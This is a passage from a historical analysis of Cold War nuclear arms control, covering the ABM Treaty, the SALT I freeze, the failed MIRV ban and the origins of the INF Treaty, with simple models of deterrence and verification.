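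But the people who ran the tests thought they still needed to test in the atmosphere. In October 1961 the directors of the American weapons laboratories pressed Kennedy for atmospheric tests of both large and small weapons. That December American and British experts agreed that without such tests the Soviet Union could gain an overall advantage within two or three years, especially in missile defence. Underground testing cost more and could not accommodate the largest bombs. The Soviet Union refused an atmospheric ban for four years, and France and China gave up good publicity to stay out of one.

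The superpowers gave up valuable nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but they could partly replace them with underground tests. This counts against the claim that rivalry alone rules out limits, because if that were true, they would not have made even this modest sacrifice. The treaty is weak evidence that rivals will stop improving the weapons themselves. A comprehensive ban would have come much closer to achieving that, but the two sides failed to agree on one.

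## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

The test ban restricted how the superpowers tested their weapons, but not how many they built. In the ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, they went further and agreed to leave their countries almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles. This was an odd thing for rivals to agree on, because missile defences are meant to save lives. The treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors (missiles that shoot down incoming warheads), and a protocol signed in 1974 reduced that to 100.

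### Why a defence can start an offensive race

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If A struck first, it would destroy 800 of B's missiles, and B would retaliate with the other 200. Now suppose A builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping one warhead. They would stop about 80 of the 1,000 warheads in a first strike by B, which hardly matters, but about 80 of the 200 in B's retaliation. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that has already attacked, and B has reason to fear it even if A only wants protection.

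B could restore its threat by building 400 more missiles, of which 80 would survive an attack. Or it could put three warheads on each of its existing missiles and aim each warhead at a separate target, an arrangement called MIRV. Its 200 surviving missiles would then carry 600 warheads, and 520 would get through, far more than before A had any defence. A now faces 3,000 warheads instead of 1,000 and has to worry about the safety of its own missiles.

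Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President Lyndon Johnson, applied this logic to projections of the actual US and Soviet forces. By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system called Nike-X. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976.

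| American defence and Soviet response | US deaths if the Soviets struck first (millions) | US deaths if the US struck first (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 | 80 |
| 25-city Nike-X, no response | 15 | 15 |
| 25-city Nike-X, 200 extra Soviet missiles | 90 | 75 |
| 50-city Nike-X, no response | 10 | 5 |
| 50-city Nike-X, 650 extra Soviet missiles | 75 | 70 |

The 25-city system needed 2,300 interceptors and about $10 billion, and 200 more Soviet missiles would cancel most of its benefit. McNamara was sure the Soviets would build them. Without them, Soviet retaliation for an American first strike could kill 15 million Americans instead of 80 million, and Moscow could not rely on that to deter a strike. The cost of responding depended on how much destruction Moscow thought deterrence required. For every American dollar, the Soviets had to spend 25 cents to threaten 22 million American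 deaths, or $1.67 to threaten 66 million.

The Joint Chiefs disagreed. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told Johnson that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react. His own figures partly support Wheeler, since the larger system would have saved 25 million people even after a Soviet build-up. But those figures depended on the interceptors working well, and McNamara did not consider a war with 75 million American dead meaningfully better than one with 100 million.

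McNamara had evidence of the reaction he predicted, because the United States was already reacting to Soviet defences. It had decided to produce missiles with MIRVs as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet system. McNamara expected the United States to have 6,931 warheads on 1,683 missiles by 1976, although the defence around Moscow was due to have only about 100 launchers. At the meeting in Austin, he admitted that the United States had overreacted. It kept fitting MIRVs after the treaty removed the danger of a nationwide Soviet defence, so that danger cannot have been the only motive.

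### From Glassboro to Moscow

Soviet leaders disliked the argument at first. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed it with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, in London in February 1967. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. But in the same conversation he said he fully understood that defences on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other.

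That June, Johnson and McNamara pressed Kosygin in person at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could begin, but Kosygin would not give a date. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that he blamed offensive weapons for world tension and suspected that the Americans wanted to limit only defences. He also saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East was unsettled. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official that McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin privately. Dobrynin also implied, in a conversation published by the National Security Archive (1967), that the Soviet military was resisting an agreement.

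In September McNamara explained the "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech in San Francisco. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a thin missile defence against China, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He had warned Johnson that refusing to build any defence would be very hard to justify to the public. Time's *The ABM* reports a joke that the system, named Sentinel, was really a defence against American Republicans.

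Kosygin agreed to talks in June 1968. The White House planned to announce on 21 August that Johnson would visit the Soviet Union, but on 20 August Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the announcement. The invasion caused only part of the delay. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Johnson tried to revive the summit within weeks, and by November his national security adviser thought Moscow was "clearly ready to go". The president-elect, Richard Nixon, objected because he wanted to conduct the negotiations himself.

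Formal talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. By December 1970 the Soviets, who had once insisted on discussing offensive weapons, were proposing a treaty on defences alone. Nixon refused because the Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly while the United States was adding none, and he wanted to use the American defence programme, by then called Safeguard, to bargain for a limit on Soviet missiles. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses his secret White House recordings to show how he and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued that limit. In January 1971 Kissinger opened private negotiations with Dobrynin, offering an ABM agreement in return for a freeze on new Soviet launchers. The Soviets accepted the outline in April.

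On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defences and that, "together with" it, they would agree on some offensive limits (Nixon, *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, 1971). The secretary of state and the chief American negotiator had learned of the private channel only the day before. Nixon wanted the credit for himself, and he often talked about the political capital Kennedy had gained from the test ban, a treaty that Nixon and Kissinger thought had little strategic importance.

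A year later the summit for the agreement was nearly cancelled. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon answered a North Vietnamese offensive by announcing that he was mining Haiphong, the port through which much Soviet aid reached North Vietnam. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian quotes Kissinger telling reporters that the United States saw no reason to postpone, and the Soviet leaders kept the invitation open. The U-2 incident had wrecked a summit in 1960 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia had prevented one in 1968, so whether such a shock stopped arms control evidently depended on how leaders chose to treat it. In 1972 both sides had strong reasons to continue. Nixon faced an election, and he believed that Soviet civilian leaders needed better relations because of their weak economy and their quarrel with China, which he had visited in February.

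### What the treaty allowed

The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces the treaty and its protocol. Each country promised not to defend its whole territory or to provide "a base for such a defense". These were the main rules:

- Each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each.
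- Around the capital, ABM radars had to stand in at most six small complexes. The missile field could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.
- Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither could give air-defence missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards.
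- Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The two permitted areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that a country could not join them into a regional defence. The 1974 protocol limited each side to one area. According to a summary of the treaty by PNND, a network of legislators working for nuclear disarmament, the Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it dismantled its system in 1976.

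Safeguard could have grown to 12 sites, but the treaty obliged the United States to abandon a second site in Montana, where construction had already begun. The negotiators also tried to cover weapons that did not yet exist. According to the State Department's letter explaining the treaty to Nixon (1972), neither side could deploy a defence that replaced interceptors or radars with new technology unless both first agreed to amend the treaty.

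The treaty had no end date, but the American delegation had declared on 9 May 1972 that the United States might withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

### Watching radars from outside

Each party monitored the other's compliance by national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to conceal anything deliberately. This was workable because missile defences of the time were large, fixed and slow to build. To track many warheads at once, a defence needed phased-array radars, which steer a beam electronically from a flat face of thousands of elements instead of turning an antenna. The face has to be big to detect small objects far away, and its orientation shows roughly which direction the radar covers.

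McNamara's memorandum of 1966 shows how much the Americans could learn about Soviet missile defences without entering the country. They knew that the Moscow defence had six complexes under construction and a seventh standing idle, with 16 launchers planned at each. They had also located three large radars that might support it. Intelligence analysts could see where the launchers were at a second network of sites, which they called Tallinn, but they knew very little about its interceptor and could not agree whether the network was for shooting down missiles or bombers.

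The negotiators dealt with this by limiting things that outsiders could observe. They defined a radar's potential as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and set a threshold of three million. A radar with an average power of 30 kilowatts and a 100-square-metre antenna would be at the limit. Any radar above it had to be in a permitted place or be used to track objects in space or monitor treaties. The negotiators also banned testing air-defence equipment against long-range missiles, since the other side could track such tests. The radar limits mattered most for preventing breakout, because a country might stockpile interceptors out of sight but would need years to build the radars to guide them.

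The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle ambiguous cases. In this joint body, one side could question an activity and the other could explain it. The two governments also used it to agree on procedures for dismantling banned equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the treaty, whenever the United States raised a Soviet activity there, the activity stopped or further information settled the concern. That is fairly accurate for the early years, but not for the whole life of the treaty. Sokov considers such bodies essential because carrying out a treaty always raises suspicions, even when nobody has cheated.

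### Why both sides agreed

Many accounts attribute the treaty to a shared acceptance of mutual vulnerability. The Soviet proposal to limit only defences fits this, as does Kosygin's early admission that defences stimulate offensive weapons. But neither government fully embraced the idea. The Soviets kept their defence of Moscow, and Nixon went on asking Congress for Safeguard. Both governments seem to have accepted that they could not escape vulnerability at a reasonable cost, whether or not they thought it desirable. That was enough for a treaty, because a government gives up little by forgoing a defence that its rival could overwhelm.

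The American system was also in trouble. McNamara had listed its technical weaknesses in 1966. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind its radars, decoys could confuse them, and nobody could test the computer programs against a real mass attack. He noted that an earlier system, which the army had wanted to deploy in 1959, would have needed replacing almost before it was ready. The same doubts applied to Safeguard, which survived a Senate vote in August 1969 by the narrowest possible margin. In May 1971 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, warned Nixon that the mere prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get money for the programme.

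Soviet officials could not count on Safeguard failing, however. Garrity and Mahan describe it as much more ambitious and capable, at least on paper, than its Soviet counterpart, and the Moscow defence used mechanically steered radars of a kind the Americans had abandoned. The timing of Soviet policy changes suggests that the American system worried them. Kosygin defended missile defences in February 1967, when he believed the United States was doing less work on them than the Soviet Union. He agreed to talks nine months after McNamara announced an American deployment, and by 1970 his government wanted to limit defences before anything else. The Soviets may also have favoured a treaty on defences alone because it would have left their missile build-up unrestricted.

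American doubts and Soviet fears made a bargain easier. Safeguard was worth more to Nixon as a bargaining chip than as a defence. He could trade it only if Congress did not cancel it first, and he lobbied senators on that ground. The outcome supports the conditional version of the race explanation. The rivals could give up this race because neither expected to win it decisively and each could detect whether the other had resumed it.

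### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, although the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who had recently launched a missile-shield programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty.

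The Commission did not resolve the dispute. Moscow responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let a group from the US Congress visit the unfinished building. In *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan instructed his delegation to the treaty's next review to seek the dismantling of the Krasnoyarsk radar and others at Gomel. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised in September 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

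The case partly bears out Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about Soviet compliance, because the Soviet Union broke a clear rule and gave a false explanation for six years. The Soviets probably chose the site for convenience, since a legal one further north-east would have meant building on permafrost, far from railways. One more radar would not have given them a nationwide defence. The United States found the radar years before it could operate, so the Soviets had paid for an enormous building and gained nothing militarily. In the model of cheating described earlier, by contrast, a cheat profits in every round before discovery. Even after the discovery, the Soviets did not comply until Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and relations with Washington had improved.

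### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and he did not accuse Russia of cheating.

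The treaty lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the war scare of 1983. It ended when relations between Washington and Moscow were better than at almost any time since they had signed it, so hostility does not explain its end. One of the main reasons American leaders had accepted the limit was their worry that Moscow would answer a new defence with more missiles. By the time they withdrew, they had largely stopped worrying about this, and the treaty required them only to give six months' notice.

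Russia at first reacted mildly. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. The two countries still kept reducing their arsenals. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed more than that at a single site, but it had forbidden defending the whole country, which was the purpose of these interceptors. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons that could evade missile defences and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, though he may have wanted some of them anyway.

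## The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, on the same day as the ABM Treaty. Both governments knew these missiles would work, unlike missile defences. The freeze stopped the growth in launchers, but each side could put as many warheads on a missile as it liked.

### What the freeze covered

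The agreement covered underground silos for land-based missiles and launch tubes on submarines. Under the text reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though it could finish those under construction. Neither could convert a launcher for a light or old missile into one for a modern heavy missile. A protocol set ceilings for submarines. Either side could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, on land or at sea.

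The text gives no total for land-based launchers. The table's figures for these launchers come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*; other accounts differ slightly.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

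At the start, the United States had 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union had 2,358, about 38 percent more. The United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 only by giving up 54 old land-based ones, which would leave its total unchanged.

Both sides could replace their missiles with better ones, provided they did not enlarge the silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. Either could withdraw on six months' notice. The State Department described the agreement to Nixon as limited in scope and time, a stopgap until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty.

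### Why Nixon accepted fewer launchers

American officials defended the unequal totals by pointing to what the agreement did not limit, above all warheads. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) cites the letter. The Pentagon's history, from the OSD Historical Office, also attributes the gap in launchers to the American lead in technology.

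The agreement did not limit long-range bombers either, and the United States had far more of them. Nor did it limit American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach the Soviet Union, or the nuclear forces of Britain and France. The Soviet delegation resented these omissions, and on 17 May 1972 it declared that the United States and its allies could have up to 50 missile submarines between them, and that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union would do the same. It added that its larger submarine allowance only partly made up for its disadvantages. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, rejected the argument, and rejected it again when the Soviets repeated it on the day of signing.

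The other American defence was that the Soviets would have built many more missiles without the agreement. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which sets out the official case, they were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The United States could not launch a new type of submarine before 1978. On this view, Nixon had stopped the Soviets from adding launchers and had given up nothing, since he had none to add. A paper from the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that this compares the agreement with a presumed future and purposely ignores the balance when the talks began. The objection is fair, and the briefing notes admit that the Soviets may not have planned to build more land-based missiles.

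This was hard to explain to voters. Marshall Wright, a State Department official, warned before the signing that only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans would accept the argument about Soviet building programmes. The rest would ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who had supported Nixon on defence, made the same complaint in Congress. When Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, he attached an amendment asking the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Jackson amendment left the freeze in force, but later negotiators knew from it that the Senate would not accept unequal totals again. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev outlined a second SALT treaty with an equal ceiling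 of 2,400 launchers each. Critics then complained that Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier loads. Equal numbers are easy to defend in public, but they do not settle which side is ahead when the weapons differ.

### Counting from orbit

As with the ABM Treaty, each side checked the other's compliance by national technical means, without inspectors. For launchers this meant mainly satellite photographs. Digging a silo takes months and heavy machinery, and the silo then stays where it is. Missile submarines come out of a few large shipyards, and the hatches over their tubes are visible from above. Missiles can be hidden in warehouses, so the negotiators limited launchers and set no limit on missiles in storage.

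The agreement repeated the ABM Treaty's bans on interfering with satellites and on deliberate concealment, so a government that blinded a satellite would break the agreement even if it had dug no extra silos. Khrushchev had refused a handful of inspectors because he thought they would spy, but his successors formally accepted satellite surveillance, which they would have found hard to prevent anyway.

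The ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. Smith specifically told the Soviets that the ban applied to submarines being fitted out or lying in port. The two sides also agreed to begin dismantling old launchers when the submarine that replaced them started its sea trials.

The agreement tended to leave out whatever satellites could not easily count. The Americans wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because compliance would be hard to verify, according to the official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Six days before the signing, they withdrew the proposal and said only that they would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides also failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the Americans announced their own definition,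 which did not bind the Soviets. Even the rule on silo size was loose. Making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by about half.

### The missing ban on MIRVs

Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so once a country had put MIRVs on some of its missiles, nobody outside could tell which ones. Radar and satellites could, however, observe flight tests. By July 1968, American intelligence had concluded that it could detect MIRV tests but could not distinguish the missiles after deployment. No military would rely on a complicated weapon it had never tested, so a ban on tests would have served as a ban on MIRVs, but only if it came early enough.

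The United States held its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968 and finished testing in the summer of 1970. The Soviet Union did not start until 1973. Smith, who also ran the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to act before Soviet testing began. In 1969 he proposed a package called "Stop Where We Are" that would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving MIRVs out would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Joint Chiefs replied that a moratorium on testing required trust in an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to show the package to the Soviets, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

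Congress wanted a ban, however, and in April 1970 the Americans made an offer. The Soviets answered with their own.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government's offer protected its own position. The Americans had almost finished testing MIRVs, so their offer would have let them legally stockpile thousands while preventing the Soviets from developing any. This would have given the Americans an excellent chance of breakout. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviets catch up in testing, and it relied on a production ban that nobody could check without inspectors.

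Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger made the American offer to satisfy Congress and designed it to fail, adding inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse them. The evidence for this is good. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted to hold the line. Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside panel under John McCloy thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors, and McCloy complained to Nixon that the offer looked unreasonable. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegates had asked to add a ban on production while keeping the demand for inspections, and that the White House refused. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though only the Americans had tested. Kissinger believed the opposite but, the delegate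 said, he "wasn't sure enough to let us try".

The Pentagon had a more respectable argument. It still worried about Soviet missile defences, which it doubted the United States could monitor reliably. American testing had finished long before the ABM Treaty eased that worry.

This episode complicates the excuse version of the race explanation, in which people cite rivalry to hide other motives. Here the White House cited verification to hide its wish to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

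### What the lead was worth

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads for all five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Whether it was wise to refuse a ban on MIRVs depended on how long that lead would last, because both countries were worse off if both had MIRVs than if neither did.

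Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use two missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, so it uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. If each missile carries eight accurate warheads, one missile can destroy four. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

The earlier model of cheating fits this choice. Let a ban be worth 3 a year to each side, let a monopoly on MIRVs be worth 4 to the side that has it, and let MIRVs on both sides be worth 2 to each. The leader does at least as well with a ban when

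δ^k ≥ 0.5,

where k is now the number of years until the other side catches up. For a government with a δ of 0.9, a ban is the better choice if the lead will last six years (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but not if it will last seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. But a government that overestimates its lead can refuse a ban that would have served it better.

Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviets would move. In 1969 Smith's agency had predicted that the Soviets could fit eight warheads to each of their largest missiles by 1978. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate it would have closed the 2,200-warhead gap in Haig's letter within five years if the United States had added none. Some American projections gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 land-based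 warheads by the mid-1980s, but the real figure was less than half that.

By March 1973 Kissinger was warning that equally good MIRVs on both sides would make "a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. That August Kissinger privately called the American stance on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

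### Competition by other means

Several historians now think American leaders meant SALT to steer the nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that this was a central purpose of the talks for Nixon and Kissinger. His article *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, assuring Nixon that under SALT I the United States could stay ahead cheaply because its technology "far outstrips the Soviet Union". The cap on launchers helped because it stopped the Soviets from answering better American warheads by building more missiles.

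Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, explains that American leaders used arms control to limit numbers and left technology free because they were confident they could win a technological contest. They doubted that a democracy could keep up with the Soviet command economy in numbers, since Congress was reluctant to pay. A review of the book in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XXIII-11*, quotes James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, telling his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect of cruise missiles is that they increase the problems of verification".

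James Cameron's book *The Double Game* gives more weight to domestic politics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), it argues that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with public demands, and used strategic language to hide what they believed. Weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details and wanted a deal before the 1972 election. After signing, Nixon told Congress that the agreements limited a "wasteful and dangerous" arms race. Meanwhile, as Cameron (2020) notes in *What History Can Teach*, his administration pressed ahead with a new submarine missile, a new bomber and studies for a new land-based missile, partly because Laird insisted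 on them.

Cameron sees the freeze less as a clever plan than as the best deal available to a president who could not get money for more launchers. Both readings fit the MIRV decision, which Nixon and Kissinger made deliberately. Cameron's reading fits the launcher totals better, because Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about those totals.

An older view is that the two countries signed because they shared an interest in stability. Thomas Schelling praised the 1972 agreements because, with launchers at rough parity and defences limited, neither side could hope to disarm the other in a first strike. Kissinger spoke of "a sort of interdependence for survival" in the same Senate briefing where he boasted of the American lead. Cameron also accepts that there was a shared interest, but he defines it more broadly, as a wish to contain threats to the two superpowers' dominance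 and so reduce the risk of war between them.

Green's critics defend parts of the older view. Charles Glaser, another contributor to the Talmadge roundtable, thinks the nuclear balance was sturdier than Green claims and that the armed services had more influence on policy. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man. Scott Sagan, like Glaser, thinks Green underrates the military bureaucracy. But in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, he finds Green's main evidence about the talks compelling and agrees that the US government used them to protect its military advantages.

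The competitive account explains American motives better than Soviet ones, and Soviet documents are scarce. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow wanted to turn its growing power into diplomatic standing. The Soviets also got a limit on American missile defences, and kept more launchers and larger missiles. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer himself distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one.

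Rivalry was one of the reasons for the 1972 limits. Nixon wanted to cap Soviet launchers because the United States was losing the competition to build them. Rivalry alone therefore cannot rule out limits, since rivals may sign them partly to compete better. The agreement is still consistent with the narrower claim that a government may accept limits where it is behind or cannot afford to compete, but refuse to limit a technology in which it expects to stay ahead.

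Maurer recommends this as policy. *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021) advises the United States not to limit weapons in which it has a decisive advantage, and to seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate. His 2018 article extends the idea to AI, suggesting that American leaders ask how to tailor restrictions to increase their country's advantage. But the other side can make the same calculation. According to a summary of another of his papers in NPEC's *Towards More Competitive Long Term Arms Control*, Maurer holds that agreements need some asymmetry but that "large, obvious asymmetries" make talks "all but impossible".

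The launcher freeze avoided that problem because the Soviets led in launchers and the Americans led in warheads, so neither side was clearly ahead overall. The United States alone led in MIRVs, and the two governments did not agree on a common ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each until November 1974, after the Soviet Union had begun to deploy its own MIRVs.

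## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987

SALT I covered missiles that could cross an ocean, but not the shorter-range ones that the Soviet Union used to threaten Western Europe. The INF Treaty, signed four years after talks had collapsed, abolished those missiles and the American weapons that matched them. It also sent inspectors to both superpowers' missile bases and factory gates, although Khrushchev had refused even a handful of inspectors in 1963.

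### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles, which were inaccurate, slow to fuel and hard to move, with the SS-20. The new missile was mobile, carried three accurate warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to cover all of Western Europe. Foreign policy had little to do with the decision to build it. Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, later said that a few men in charge of military industry made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton recount this in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

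American officials thought their existing forces were enough to deter an attack, but West European governments wanted a visible response. In December 1979 NATO adopted the dual-track decision. The United States would offer talks on limiting these missiles while preparing to deploy its own in five European countries: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft.

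In November 1981 Reagan proposed the *zero option*, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Since the American missiles were not yet in place, an American diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds".

The Soviet Union had reason to wait, because large anti-nuclear movements were campaigning against the missiles in the countries due to receive them. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that most analysts thought Moscow hoped these protests would stop the deployment. But the first cruise missiles reached Britain in November 1983, despite demonstrations by the women of the Greenham Common peace camp. When Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany later that month, the Soviet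 delegation walked out of the negotiations.

### Reykjavik and the package

Talks resumed in March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Some of the thinking behind his later proposals came from the Soviet General Staff. Its war plans assumed troops would advance 150 kilometres a day into Western Europe. But studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50 kilometres a day, and that most would die of radiation. Nuclear weapons in Europe therefore cancelled the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

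In 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had his experts draft a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, beginning with halving long-range weapons and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev announced it in January 1986. According to his spokesman, the drafters expected the Americans to refuse, much as the Americans who drafted the zero option in 1981 had expected the Soviets to refuse. Gorbachev and Reagan both took the plan more seriously than its drafters did. Reagan wrote in his diary that some of his advisers wanted to call it a publicity stunt and that he had said no.

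When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, they came close to agreeing in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. On intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev stopped asking for limits on British and French forces and agreed to remove the missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. But he offered this only in a package with limits on Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Gorbachev feared the United States could use to attack from space. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

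Over the next four months Gorbachev changed his mind about the package. Two Soviet scientists, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, had advised him that SDI would not work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow forum for a separate agreement on the missiles and discussed the idea privately with two American scientists. In early February a group of prominent Americans including Henry Kissinger told Akhromeyev that the package made progress impossible.

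On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in a long memorandum to "untie the package". Yakovlev argued that the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that only a striking concession would produce a treaty before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a new offer would soften the reaction in Europe. The memorandum said little about Soviet security or SDI, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published a summary of it. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed to the proposal the next day.

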